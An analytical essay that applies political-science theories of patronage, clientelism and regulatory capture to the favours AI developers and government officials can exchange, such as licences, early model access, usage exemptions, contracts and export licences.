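# Patronage as a model of how AI developers gain influence over officials, and how it differs from trading favours for votes

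## What do "patronage" and "regulatory capture" mean?

Patronage is a repeated exchange of discretionary favours for support, in which each side gives because the other does. A party boss in a nineteenth-century American city might find a man a job on the city payroll, and the man's family would then vote for the party at every election. If they stopped, he would lose the job. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The two ideas come from separate literatures, one largely about politicians and voters, the other about railways, airlines and banks. Both ideas are relevant to companies that develop artificial intelligence. Such a company can offer officials a cheap licence, early use of a new model or permission to do what its rules forbid other customers, and officials can offer contracts,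 approvals or lax enforcement. Whether such a trade is patronage, and if so whether it would explain capture, depends on definitions that scholars have argued over for half a century.

### The parts of a patronage exchange

Political scientists usually treat patronage as a type of clientelism, the exchange of favours for support, whether the favours come from public office or private resources. The patron controls a scarce benefit and sets the terms on which the client receives it in return for support. In *Clientelism*, a review of the field, Hicken (2011) found no generally accepted definition but identified four elements that many definitions share: a two-sided tie between patron and client, contingency, hierarchy and iteration.

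Every definition includes contingency. The patron gives the favour only if the client has given or credibly promised support, and withdraws it otherwise. The client's support depends on the favour in the same way. The two can happen months apart. A man may vote in November for a job that falls vacant in spring, so each side needs a way to find out whether the other kept its part, which political scientists call monitoring. Hicken gives an example from Singapore, where the government began counting and reporting votes by ward in the 1980s. A ward there is roughly one apartment block, and most citizens lived in public housing, so the ruling People's Action Party could now see which blocks had voted against it. It openly tied housing services to support, and blocks that backed the opposition could expect to come last for upgrades.

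The two-sided tie is more contentious. Early scholars pictured a patron and a client who dealt with each other face to face. Later research found long chains of brokers who deliver favours, gather support and report on who complied, so a client at the bottom might never meet the patron at the top. Most scholars answer that each link in such a chain is still a personal relationship. The political scientists Herbert Kitschelt and Steven Wilkinson go further and accept that a benefit to a whole group can be clientelist if it depends on the group's support. The Singapore blocks fit that description, since no single household had struck a bargain with the party.

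Hierarchy was central to the older definitions. Scott (1972), in *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia*, described a largely instrumental friendship in which a person of higher socioeconomic status uses influence and resources to protect or benefit a person of lower status, who repays with general support and assistance, including personal services. Borrowing from the sociologist Peter Blau, Scott wrote that the relationship is unequal in that the client depends heavily on one patron, while the patron depends only slightly on each of many clients, much as an insurance company depends only slightly on each policyholder. Recent definitions tend to leave hierarchy out, although Hicken observes that nearly all the studies built on them still assume it. Kitschelt and Wilkinson are again the exception, since they start by treating the client as the one who delegates and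 the politician as the one who serves. Susan Stokes, another political scientist, sees the reverse, with politicians holding voters to account for their votes.

Scholars also disagree about whether the client takes part willingly. When a patron can threaten violence or legal trouble, the exchange hardly seems voluntary, and some scholars refuse to call such cases clientelism. Newman (2025), in *Social Theory and the Sociology of Clientelism*, finds the field still split over whether clients benefit or are exploited, and proposes that clients often start the relationship by asking for a patron. An agency that seeks an AI company's favour may therefore end up as dependent on it as one that the company courted. A company and a government department are not ranked by social status, as a landlord and a tenant are, so to identify the patron an observer has to ask which of them controls something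 the other cannot easily get elsewhere.

Iteration means that the two sides expect to deal with each other again, and Hicken treats it as essential. Repeated dealings let each side learn whether the other is reliable and punish a broken promise next time. They also help politicians cope with the secret ballot, which prevents them from seeing how anyone voted.

### Whether the patron must hold public office

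Many authors use "patronage" and "clientelism" interchangeably. Others use "patronage" more narrowly. Some of them limit it to public-sector jobs given for political support, as in the American "spoils system" to which the city job belongs, while others include any benefit that comes from public office, so the patron must hold office or at least have access to the state's resources.

An AI developer fits neither version. It holds no office, and it owns the licences, model access and exemptions it hands out. Hicken cites a distinction by Luis Fernando Medina and Stokes between patrons who control resources only while they hold office and patrons who control them whoever wins the election. A company with a sought-after model is the second kind, like a landowner or a big local employer. In the strict sense of the terms, it could act as a patron in a clientelist exchange but could not practise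 patronage. An official who gave companies contracts in return for their political support could do both.

The word "patronage" is commonly used in a broad sense that covers a company's conditional favours. But much of what scholars know about patronage concerns parties that pay their supporters with public money, and those findings may not hold for a firm that spends its own.

### Favours that are not patronage

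Politicians often give benefits to particular people, and most of this is not clientelism. Hicken counts a benefit as clientelist if it is targeted at some people and not others, and if receiving it depends on political support. A benefit given to people because they are farmers, are poor or live in the district is targeted, but it is clientelist only if it also depends on how they voted.

Thailand's case contrasts with Singapore's. Thaksin Shinawatra won poor rural voters with a cheap, 30-baht health scheme and a debt moratorium for farmers. He aimed both at particular groups and plainly hoped for their votes. But people who qualified received the health cards and debt relief even in constituencies that had supported the opposition. That makes them programmatic benefits, which go to everyone who qualifies under published rules, regardless of their political support.

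| Benefit | Targeted? | Conditional on support? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public good for the whole nation | No | No | Programmatic policy |
| Thailand's health cards and debt relief | Yes | No | Programmatic benefit |
| Spending steered to a politician's home district | Yes | No | Pork |
| Singapore's housing upgrades | Yes | Yes | Clientelism, with a group as client |
| A city job for a family's votes | Yes | Yes | Patronage, even in the narrowest sense |
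| Cash outside a polling station for a premarked ballot | Yes | Yes | Vote buying, and clientelist only if the relationship continues |

The two questions cannot distinguish the one-off bribe in the last row from patronage, because both are targeted and conditional. Only iteration separates them. Hicken's example is the bribe that a policeman demands from someone he does not expect to meet again. A company that paid an official once for one decision would have committed bribery, which may be worse than patronage, but the theory of patronage would do little to explain why the two sides kept their bargain.

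A benefit can also look like patronage when it has no condition attached. Scott noted that cabinet ministers in Malaysia travelled the country giving government cheques to mosques and temples so that public money would seem a personal gift, and that members of the US Congress claim credit for decisions they had no part in.

Conditions are seldom written down, so Hicken suggests signs of whether a candidate's gift carries any. If anyone who turns up can have the gift, like a T-shirt thrown to the crowd at a parade, it is probably not part of a bargain. If voters commonly take gifts from several candidates, the candidates can't be expecting much in return. The more effort a candidate puts into checking what recipients do afterwards, the more likely it is that the gift came with conditions. An investigator could similarly ask whether a software discount was open to any agency, whether the agency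 accepted similar offers from rival firms, and whether the company kept track of how the officials behaved.

### Regulatory capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He wrote that an industry wants four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and fixed prices. It usually prefers control over entry to money, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it. As an example of control over entry, Stigler cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also saw the railways' influence in weight limits for trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000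 pounds for trucks serving one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

This theory already includes an exchange. The industry is the buyer and a political party is the seller, and the industry pays in votes and in resources such as campaign contributions, fund-raising work and jobs for party workers. Stigler conjectured that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so an industry can easily reward a legislator by sending business to the legislator's firm, whereas it would have to bribe a physician. Still, this is closer to a purchase than to patronage, because Stigler did not require the two sides to deal repeatedly or to watch each other. His industry is also the client, like the family in the story of the city job, because it pays with votes for something the state controls.

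Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though readers have attached it to him ever since. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the article's most famous line as the leading example. A deeper problem is Stigler's advice that scholars infer a regulation's purpose from who gained from it. Almost any regulation moves income from some people to others, so a scholar who looks for winners will find them, whether or not they helped bring the regulation about.

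Later writers focused on what firms do. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed models of several routes to influence, including the revolving door (the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate), lobbying through information, and coercive pressure. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* credits Dal Bó with defining capture as the process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that supposedly supervise them. This definition covers threats and persuasion as well as payment, but sets no standard of proof.

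Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a standard for diagnosing capture. Anyone who alleges it should first state what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they should show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard may miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

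Carpenter and Moss's test excludes a letter that scholars have long quoted as evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the commission regulating the railways would lean further towards the railways' view as it got older. The letter was even read out on the Senate floor. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records one interested man's prediction and contains no direct evidence of what the commission did. They think Stigler's airline board probably comes closest of any American case to passing the test, but that it still falls short on the industry's action and intent.

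Capture also varies in degree and direction. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the compromised regulation than with none, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. In Stigler's account, industries wanted rules that kept rivals out. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms want fewer rules, or rules that nobody enforces. Writers on AI raise both concerns. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, follows Stigler in warning that the largest technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none, but most also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI did not yet reflect capture.

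The same interviews show that the first part of the test is hard to meet. Asked what AI regulation should achieve for the public, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts differed on other goals, including innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This is sensible where such statutes exist, but it helps less where legislators have not yet decided what they want.

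Capture can occur without favours. Carpenter and Moss say that their definition does not depend on any particular mechanism, and the mechanisms they have in mind include implicit bribes, threats of retaliation, and long acquaintance that leads a regulator to think like the industry. Patronage is one possible cause of capture, but it can also run for years without causing it, if the favours never move regulation away from the public interest. To show that patronage was the cause in a given case, an investigator would need evidence of a repeated and conditional exchange, evidence of a harmful shift in policy, and some reason to believe that the shift would have been smaller, or would not have happened, if the favours had stopped.

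## How does a patron make voters keep the bargain when the ballot is secret?

American party bosses continued to operate after most states brought in the secret ballot around 1891, and parties in Mexico, Italy and Bulgaria have since traded favours for votes under secret ballots. This is puzzling because a secret ballot should make votes impossible to buy. A voter can accept a bag of food from one party and then vote for another without the first party seeing. The party can cheat too, by promising to deliver food after the election and then keeping it. If each side expects the other to cheat, the party has no reason to offer food.

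### Stokes's repeated game

Stokes (2005), in *Perverse Accountability*, treats the trade as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. The party cheats by withholding the favour, and the voter cheats by voting for someone else. In her scoring, each side gets 3 if neither cheats and 2 if both do. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 1. When the two sides meet only once, both cheat.

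But a party and a voter expect to deal with each other at every election, so the party can stop the favours if he cheats, and he can stop voting for it if the favours stop. Stokes assumes that both sides follow the harshest version of this rule, in which a single discovered betrayal ends the exchange for good. Her research team asked an organiser for the Peronists, the Argentine party with the deepest roots in working-class neighbourhoods, how she responded when she suspected that someone had taken her favours and voted for another party. "He's dead," she answered. "He died, forever."

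In many repeated games, each player can see what the other did last time. In Stokes's game, the voter knows whether the food arrived, but the party learns of a hostile vote only with some probability. If that probability were zero, the voter would have no reason to comply. Stokes calls the arrangement "perverse accountability" because the party rewards voters for how they voted, when in a democracy voters are supposed to judge the party on what it did in office.

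The model also implies that a party should give food to voters who are indifferent or mildly opposed to it. Loyal supporters would vote for it anyway, so they can't credibly threaten to leave if the food stops, and strong opponents would rather go without the food than vote for the party. Among the indifferent and mildly opposed, the party should prefer the poor, because a bag of food that costs the party little is worth a lot to them. Votes should also be easier to buy when the rival parties have similar programmes, since voters then give up less by switching.

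### How often the party has to catch a cheat

Stokes places voters and parties along a line from left to right. The condition below is a simplification that does not appear in her article. It replaces the line with a single cost but gives the same fraction as hers.

Suppose a party gives a voter a favour worth *b* to him at every election, and voting against his own preference makes him worse off by *c*. If he cheats, the party finds out with probability *p*, in which case it never gives him anything again. A benefit at the next election is worth δ times as much to him as the same benefit today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

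A voter who always complies gains *b* − *c* each time. Added up over all future elections, with each counting δ times as much as the one before, this comes to:

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ)

A voter who always cheats gains the whole of *b*, but he receives the next favour only if the party has failed to catch him. Each later election therefore counts for δ(1 − *p*) times as much as the one before, and his total is:

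*b* / (1 − δ + δ*p*)

He complies if the first total is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to:

*c* ≤ *b* · δ*p* / (1 − δ + δ*p*)

A voter who considers cheating once and then complying again faces the same threshold. Stokes calls the fraction that multiplies *b* lambda. In her version, *c* is the ideological distance between the two parties multiplied by the voter's distance from their midpoint.

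The table gives the largest sacrifice the voter will make for a favour worth 10, first if he is patient (δ = 0.9) and then if he cares much less about the future (δ = 0.5).

| Chance that the party catches a cheat | Largest *c*, patient voter | Largest *c*, impatient voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| Certain | 9.0 | 5.0 |

If a voter is patient, a party that catches one cheat in ten has more than half the hold over him that it would have if it caught every one. Monitoring can therefore be quite poor and still work, but if the party catches only one cheat in a hundred, the voter will give up hardly anything.

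A party has less hold over voters who are impatient or doubt that it will still be around, because they place less value on favours it might do them later. Stokes saw this in Lima in 1985, when a party with no local roots opened a soup kitchen in a working-class neighbourhood shortly before an election. Residents predicted that the kitchen would close right after the vote, as it did, and the party's appeal for their support did not sway them.

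The simplified condition covers only the voter's side of the bargain. For the party to keep paying, the vote must be worth more to it than the favour costs, and in Stokes's model it must also fear losing the voter for good if it stops. The arithmetic isn't specific to elections. An official whose decisions are on the public record would be far easier to catch breaking the bargain, though other parts of the comparison would change too.

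### Brokers and the Argentine evidence

A party raises its chance of catching cheats mainly by employing brokers who live among its voters. They can see who came to the rally and who accepted a lift to the polling station, though not how anyone voted. One Argentine organiser said that neighbours who had voted for another party gave themselves away by avoiding eye contact. Brokers also know their neighbours' characters, which helps them decide who gets a handout. Another organiser, who had about 40 voters to bring to the polls and only ten bags of food, gave the bags to those who complained the most.

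Some voting methods make it easier for a broker to check or influence how people vote. American parties once printed their own ballots on paper of a distinctive weight or colour. New Jersey's first voting machines, in 1890, clicked in a way that let a party official standing nearby work out whom the voter had chosen. When Stokes wrote, Argentina had a secret ballot, but the parties still printed the ballot slips. A voter could pick one up inside the booth or bring one that a party worker had given him. A Peronist organiser explained that she handed out slips in the taxi to the polling station and then put people straight into the queue, so they could swap slips only inside the booth.

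Stokes tested her model on a survey of 1,920 adults in three provinces, Buenos Aires, Córdoba and Misiones. A polling firm carried out the survey in December 2001 and January 2002, two months after a national legislative election. Only 7 percent of respondents said they had received goods from a party during the campaign, although 44 percent said parties had handed things out in their neighbourhood. Among people with low incomes, 12 percent said they had received something, usually food, and about one in five of those recipients said it had influenced their vote. People may well have been ashamed to admit that they took goods or that the goods influenced their vote, so the true figures could be higher.

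Several results fit the idea that monitoring matters. People in smaller towns, where neighbours know each other's business, were more likely to receive goods and to say that the goods had influenced them. Stokes concedes that this could merely mean goods are easier to deliver in small towns, so she puts more weight on where voters got their ballot slips. The 15 percent of respondents who voted with a slip from a party worker were also more likely to report gifts and influence. Stokes estimated that a poor Peronist woman had a 13 percent chance of receiving a gift and being swayed by it if she voted with such a slip, and a 7 percent chance if she took one in the booth. The margins of error around the two estimates overlap, but the association across the whole sample was statistically significant.

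Many Argentines also doubted that their vote was secret. In a second survey, of 2,000 people in four provinces in 2003, 37 percent thought party workers could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted.

Brusco, Nazareno and Stokes (2004), in *Vote Buying in Argentina*, used the first survey to examine whether the gifts changed votes. They estimated that a typical Peronist sympathiser had a 49 percent chance of voting for the party's presidential candidate without a Peronist gift and a 66 percent chance with one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares gifts from the 2001 campaign with votes from 1999. The researchers had accidentally left out the question about 2001 votes. The party may have been rewarding people who had already supported it, which would fit the theory of a continuing exchange but would not show that a gift wins a vote.

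People might also repay a gift out of gratitude, with no fear of losing the next one. A woman in a poor district of Buenos Aires told the sociologist Javier Auyero that she went to an organiser's rallies because she owed it to the organiser, who had given her medicine and milk. Brusco and colleagues asked respondents whether people who receive campaign goods feel obliged to vote for the party that gave them. A slight majority said yes, but they tended to have high incomes, live in big cities and dislike the Peronists. The people who received gifts from parties were poorer and more Peronist, and lived in smaller places. The belief that recipients feel obliged was therefore most common among people who weren't receiving the gifts. This counts against gratitude as the main reason voters keep the bargain, though it could still explain the behaviour of someone like Auyero's informant.

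A party can hire brokers to watch its voters, but its leaders can't easily tell whether a broker is working for the party or for himself. Stokes, Dunning and colleagues (2013), in *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism*, argue that brokers distribute benefits differently from how party leaders would, that this hurts parties, and that parties go to great lengths to monitor their brokers.

### Paying for turnout

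A party can avoid much of the difficulty by paying people to turn out, because anyone standing outside a polling station can see who goes in. Nichter (2008), in *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?*, argues that much of what scholars take for vote buying is a reward to the party's own supporters for turning out. The party doesn't need to know how they voted, because they already prefer it and would otherwise only be tempted to stay at home. It can also pay opponents not to vote, and check that they stayed away.

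In Stokes's model the gifts go to mild opponents, and in Nichter's they go to strong supporters who might not otherwise vote. Nichter re-examined Stokes's Argentine data and concluded that they fit turnout buying better than vote buying, although he thinks parties do both. Stokes had already noticed that nearly 60 percent of the people who received gifts from the Peronists rated the party "good", when her model led her to expect more who rated it "bad". She suggested that some of them were really indifferent, or that the gift had improved their opinion.

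On the other hand, only 10 percent of recipients rated the party "very good", against 31 percent of everyone else, so the Peronists seem to have passed over the people who liked them most. This fits Stokes's account, but it would also fit Nichter's if those people were going to vote anyway. The survey doesn't show which account is right, because respondents were asked whether a party had given them something, not what the party wanted in return. The party slips are harder to explain as turnout buying. A party that only wanted its supporters to vote would have less reason to make sure which slip they carried, unless it was doing them a service.

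### Rewarding whole districts

A patron can still see vote totals when the ballot is secret, so Singapore's People's Action Party (PAP) could tie housing upgrades to each ward's vote. Goh (1996), in *Speech by Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong at the Completion Ceremony*, defended the link to residents of newly upgraded flats on 31 December, just before the general election of January 1997. He argued that upgrading was part of the PAP's programme and that other parties offered different ones. "If you choose the opposition, you are rejecting the programme of the PAP," he said, and he asked how the party could then go ahead with the work.

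A party that wins a national election can carry out an ordinary policy promise everywhere, including in places that voted against it, as Thaksin did with his health cards. Goh described upgrades as such a promise, and the PAP could have treated all estates alike after it won in 1997. But Ostwald and Riambau (2021) report in *Voting Behavior under Doubts of Ballot Secrecy* that the party had announced before the election that it would not. They add that such collective rewards and punishments have continued, and that most Singaporeans now take them for granted.

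Collective punishment deters individuals only weakly, because one vote among hundreds barely changes a block's total. A resident who prefers the opposition can vote for it and still hope that the neighbours will earn everyone a new walkway. In the condition above, *p* becomes the chance that his own vote loses the block its upgrade. That chance is larger in a smaller group, so counting by ward gave the government more leverage than counting by constituency would have. Neighbours may also pressure each other because they all stand to lose. Turnout buying would have achieved little in Singapore, where voting is compulsory and between 92 and 96 percent of the electorate votes.

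### Doubts about secrecy

A voter weighs how likely he thinks he is to be found out. If he wrongly believes that the party can see his vote, he will behave as though it could.

Every Singaporean ballot carries a unique number, which makes it technically possible to trace a vote. The practice began under British rule in 1947, and officials defend it as a protection against fraud. The government has long said that it does not trace votes, opposition parties agree that the ballot is secret, and Ostwald and Riambau found no evidence of tracing. Even so, they estimate from a 2020 online survey that about 28 percent of voters have doubts about secrecy, and that 11 percent believe the government punishes individuals who vote against it. About 5 percent said they had voted for the PAP against their own preference because of such fears.

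Ostwald and Riambau estimate that doubts about ballot secrecy changed the vote by 3 to 5 percent. They calculate that, at the top of that range, the PAP would have lost twelve more of the 93 seats in the 2020 election if nobody had held these doubts, but would still have kept its two-thirds majority. The estimate relies on people's own accounts of why they voted as they did. The strongest predictor of doubting ballot secrecy was a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, so some of the doubters might have been hard to reassure whatever the government did.

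A party can also make voters doubt that the ballot is secret by offering them gifts. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, reason that if gifts are worthwhile only for parties that can monitor voters, then a gift is evidence that the party giving it can do so. A voter who receives one concludes that his ballot is less secret than he had thought, and complies. The inference is sound only if some parties can monitor and punish voters, but in their model such parties can be very rare.

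They tested the first step on 1,043 Mexicans, who read about an imaginary election. Half read that a broker for a rival candidate had offered them goods, and half that he had not. All then rated how likely the broker was to be able to find out their vote, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those with the offer averaged 1.22, and the others 1.04. About 34 percent of those with the offer thought it not at all likely, compared with about 41 percent of the others. The difference is modest, and the respondents were only imagining the offer.

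In the second experiment, 70 students at New York University Abu Dhabi played for real money, taking turns as voter and candidate. On average, 40 percent of candidates could see the vote and fine a voter who took the gift and cheated. Only the candidate knew whether he had this power. An offer raised the estimated chance that the voter would choose the candidate from 6 to 63 percent. When the researchers later asked 60 of the students to guess whether a candidate could see the vote, 83 percent said yes if he had made an offer and 10 percent if he had not.

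The students had good reason to treat an offer as a sign that the candidate could monitor. Candidates with the power to monitor made an offer about 64 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for candidates without it. Given these rates, a candidate who made an offer had roughly a 70 percent chance of being able to monitor. The students' average estimate was 75 percent, after Ascencio and Chang adjusted for how confident they were. But Ascencio and Chang had set the rewards so that this inference would make sense. In a real election, more parties might bluff, and voters who noticed that cheats went unpunished would presumably stop treating offers as a sign of monitoring.

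### Whether parties monitor at all

Allen Hicken, whose review supplied the four elements of clientelism, has since become sceptical about monitoring. In 2020 he and another political scientist, Noah Nathan, argued that recent research contained surprisingly little evidence of parties checking on individual voters and punishing those who cheat. In many studies, politicians handed out favours knowing that they could not enforce the bargain. Hicken and Nathan concluded that the question of how parties enforce it had been a distraction.

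In *Buying Brokers*, Hicken, Aspinall and colleagues (2022) studied an Indonesian election using surveys of voters and brokers, group discussions and candidates' lists of who was to get cash. Candidates spent heavily, but the researchers found little sign that the money bought votes or turnout. Candidates used it to buy the loyalty of well-connected brokers, who then made token payments to the voters they regarded as theirs, mainly to protect their turf. Hardly anyone monitored the voters or the brokers. Hicken and colleagues conclude that the payments were unconditional, which would mean that they were not clientelism.

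This is a serious objection to any claim that gifts to voters are always part of an enforced exchange. It is less damaging to Stokes's model, because Indonesian elections lack what the model requires. Candidates there compete as individuals with weak parties behind them, so they have no permanent network of neighbours to watch voters and little prospect of a long relationship with them. Both *p* and δ are therefore low, and the condition implies that votes cannot be bought. The model doesn't explain why candidates pay anyway. Some scholars think that gifts show voters that a candidate is a serious contender, which would work without monitoring.

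In the newest survey of the subject, *Clientelism: How It Works, Why It Persists and How to Break It*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Graham, Larreguy and Querubín (2026) review the evidence on what makes brokers keep their bargains with politicians, and voters with brokers, under three headings: monitoring, selection and social networks. They argue that clientelism undermines electoral accountability and encourages politicians to enrich themselves and neglect public goods.

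Selection may explain part of the disagreement. A broker who knows the neighbours well can give the food to people who are likely to keep their word, and then has little need to check on them. Researchers would then find few punishments, but they would also find few if voters believed the threat and complied, or if there had never been a threat. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow voters whom a party suspected of cheating and see whether the favours stopped. The Argentine surveys recorded who received gifts and who felt watched, but did not follow suspected cheats. Evidence of what happens to cheats comes mainly from the accounts of organisers like the one who spoke of the dead man.

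## What can an AI developer give an official, and what can the official give back?

A Peronist organiser in Argentina gave out bags of food in return for votes. AI developers and officials can exchange a wider range of things, some of which suit patronage better than others. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2016), in *Clientelistic Politics and Economic Development*, argue that discretion separates clientelism from ordinary spending on a favoured group. A politician decides informally who gets a clientelist benefit and can refuse anyone. A software licence or a safety review therefore suits patronage better when the giver is free to refuse it.

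### What a developer can give

The table covers favours that a developer can provide from its own products and staff.

| Favour | Who mainly benefits | Developer's discretion | Possible effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted licence | The agency | Low if every agency can buy at a published price, high if the developer negotiates each deal | The agency may come to rely on a product that it should be ready to suspend |
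| Early or restricted model access | The agency, and staff who gain skills and standing | High, unless a law or agreement requires access | Testers can find dangers sooner, but may fear losing access if they criticise |
| Usage exemption | The agency | High | It can permit protective work, or harm that the general rule would have prevented |
| Private briefing | The officials who attend, and their office | High | Officials hear of risks early, from a company that wants them to take its view |
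| Seconded engineer | The agency, and the engineer if he keeps company shares | Shared, since the agency must accept the engineer | The agency gains scarce skills, but company staff may sit close to decisions about the company |

Most of these favours go to an institution. A man given a city job through patronage took home the wages, so he had a strong personal reason to keep his side of the bargain. An official who signs for a discounted licence, such as the one-dollar licences that some developers offered US agencies in 2025, gets no direct personal benefit but may still gain by looking like an effective manager or getting work done faster. A campaign donation or a future job would benefit the official more directly, but a company doesn't need an AI model to offer either.

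A patron also needs to be able to stop the favour. Bardhan and Mookherjee report that recurring benefits suit clientelism better than one-time benefits, because they help each side hold the other to the bargain. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer, so access is closer to a recurring benefit, such as a job, than to a one-time benefit, such as a bag of food. A developer can't take back a briefing it has already given. In November 2024, Meta allowed US national-security agencies and contractors to use its Llama models, as Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* reported. Its general policy forbade military use. Meta could cancel this permission, but it couldn't recall the model, because anyone can copy Llama.

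Early access is the hardest favour to judge, because safety testers need it to do their work and usually can get an unreleased model only from its developer. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes giving the UK's AI Safety Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institute tested the model and shared the results with its US counterpart. A regulator would want this kind of testing, but a tester who depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next model might soften a report on the current one.

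Other agencies get access in order to use the models. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company set up "trusted access" partnerships for cyber defence with eight countries and with EU institutions in about a month. It also widened access to GPT-Rosalind, which it offers for public health and biodefence work, for selected US and allied partners. OpenAI had discretion over who got access. Refusing everyone would also have reduced safety if the models help defenders more than attackers.

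Officials sometimes request briefings themselves. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report that staff on at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings from Anthropic about the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model the company had restricted. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. A committee may ask for a briefing because it wants to supervise a company, but the company still decides how much to disclose, and the staff may have nobody else to ask.

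Developers can lend engineers who stay on the company's payroll while working alongside officials. OpenAI advertised for a *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* to "embed with our most strategic government and public sector customers". Small Wars Journal (2026), citing a Financial Times report based on anonymous sources, said about six Anthropic engineers were at the National Security Agency, helping it use Mythos.

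Other engineers take leave and become federal employees. The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025, aims to recruit 1,000 people. OPM named OpenAI, xAI, Google Public Sector and Meta among the first corporate partners. Their employees can serve for two years, keep their shares and then return to their company, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025). The Justice Department has since cleared recruits to keep even unvested company stock, though ethics experts quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) were sceptical. Federal law bars employees from decisions that would directly affect their own finances, and OPM's director, Scott Kupor, has promised further guardrails, according to Fortune (2026).

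The Tech Force is a doubtful example of a developer's favour, since the government designed it, pays the salaries and also recruits people from elsewhere. The government still needs technical staff. According to Nextgov/FCW, the administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of their posts in 2025. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners, describes federal teams with AI expertise as "typically small, overextended".

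### Exemptions in developers' published rules

Developers have put their discretion over exemptions in writing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence "without our review and approval". The company may also grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions" to some of its other restrictions. It considers the partner's identity, the intended use, the safeguards that apply and the partner's commitments on compliance. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

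OpenAI set limits on this discretion in its July 2026 statement of principles. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. The principles still do not rule out offensive military operations or some help with targeting, which OpenAI promises to scrutinise more closely. The company expects its decisions to build up into a body of "case law", but it promises to share these precedents only internally. An outsider therefore could not check whether two agencies with similar requests had received similar answers.

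Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that adapt the company's restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, provided the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The exceptions the company described in 2024 let carefully selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking or give warning of military activity. The company kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations, and at first it limited the exceptions to models in a lower tier of its own risk scale.

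Both companies can refuse an exemption, so their exemptions are discretionary. Both also attach conditions on how the customer uses the model, but patronage needs a condition on how the customer treats the company. Neither policy contains one, though a developer that wanted such a condition would be unlikely to publish it. An investigator would learn more by comparing the agencies that received exemptions with those the companies refused.

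### What an official can give back

An official's possible returns also differ in who benefits and how freely the official can grant them.

| Return | Who benefits | Official's discretion | Possible effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | One company | Considerable, within procurement rules | The agency loses a tool if it later finds the model unsafe |
| Export licence | One company, for one set of exports | Considerable where officials judge each case | Chips or models may reach users whom the controls aim to exclude |
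| Faster or lighter review | One company, or every applicant if the procedure changes | High if staff choose the order and depth of checks | Speed may do no harm, but thinner checks can miss dangers |
| Pre-emption of state law | Every developer that the state laws cover | Low for any one official | State safeguards disappear, and the federal ones may be weaker or stronger |
| Forbearance | One company or a whole industry | High | The rule protects nobody while officials ignore it |

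A contract is the most obvious thing officials can give back, and they can quickly move it from one supplier to another. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network after the department's relationship with Anthropic broke down, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gives Pentagon AI Model Access After Anthropic Dustup* (2026). The timing shows that the department had a choice of supplier, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI had done anyone a favour.

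Export licences would be harder to trade because the officials who benefit from early access to models don't issue them. A developer that wants to build data centres abroad may need the US Commerce Department to license the export of advanced chips. The same department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, but a different office handles licences. The trade would need someone senior enough to direct both offices, or a broker who could deal with each.

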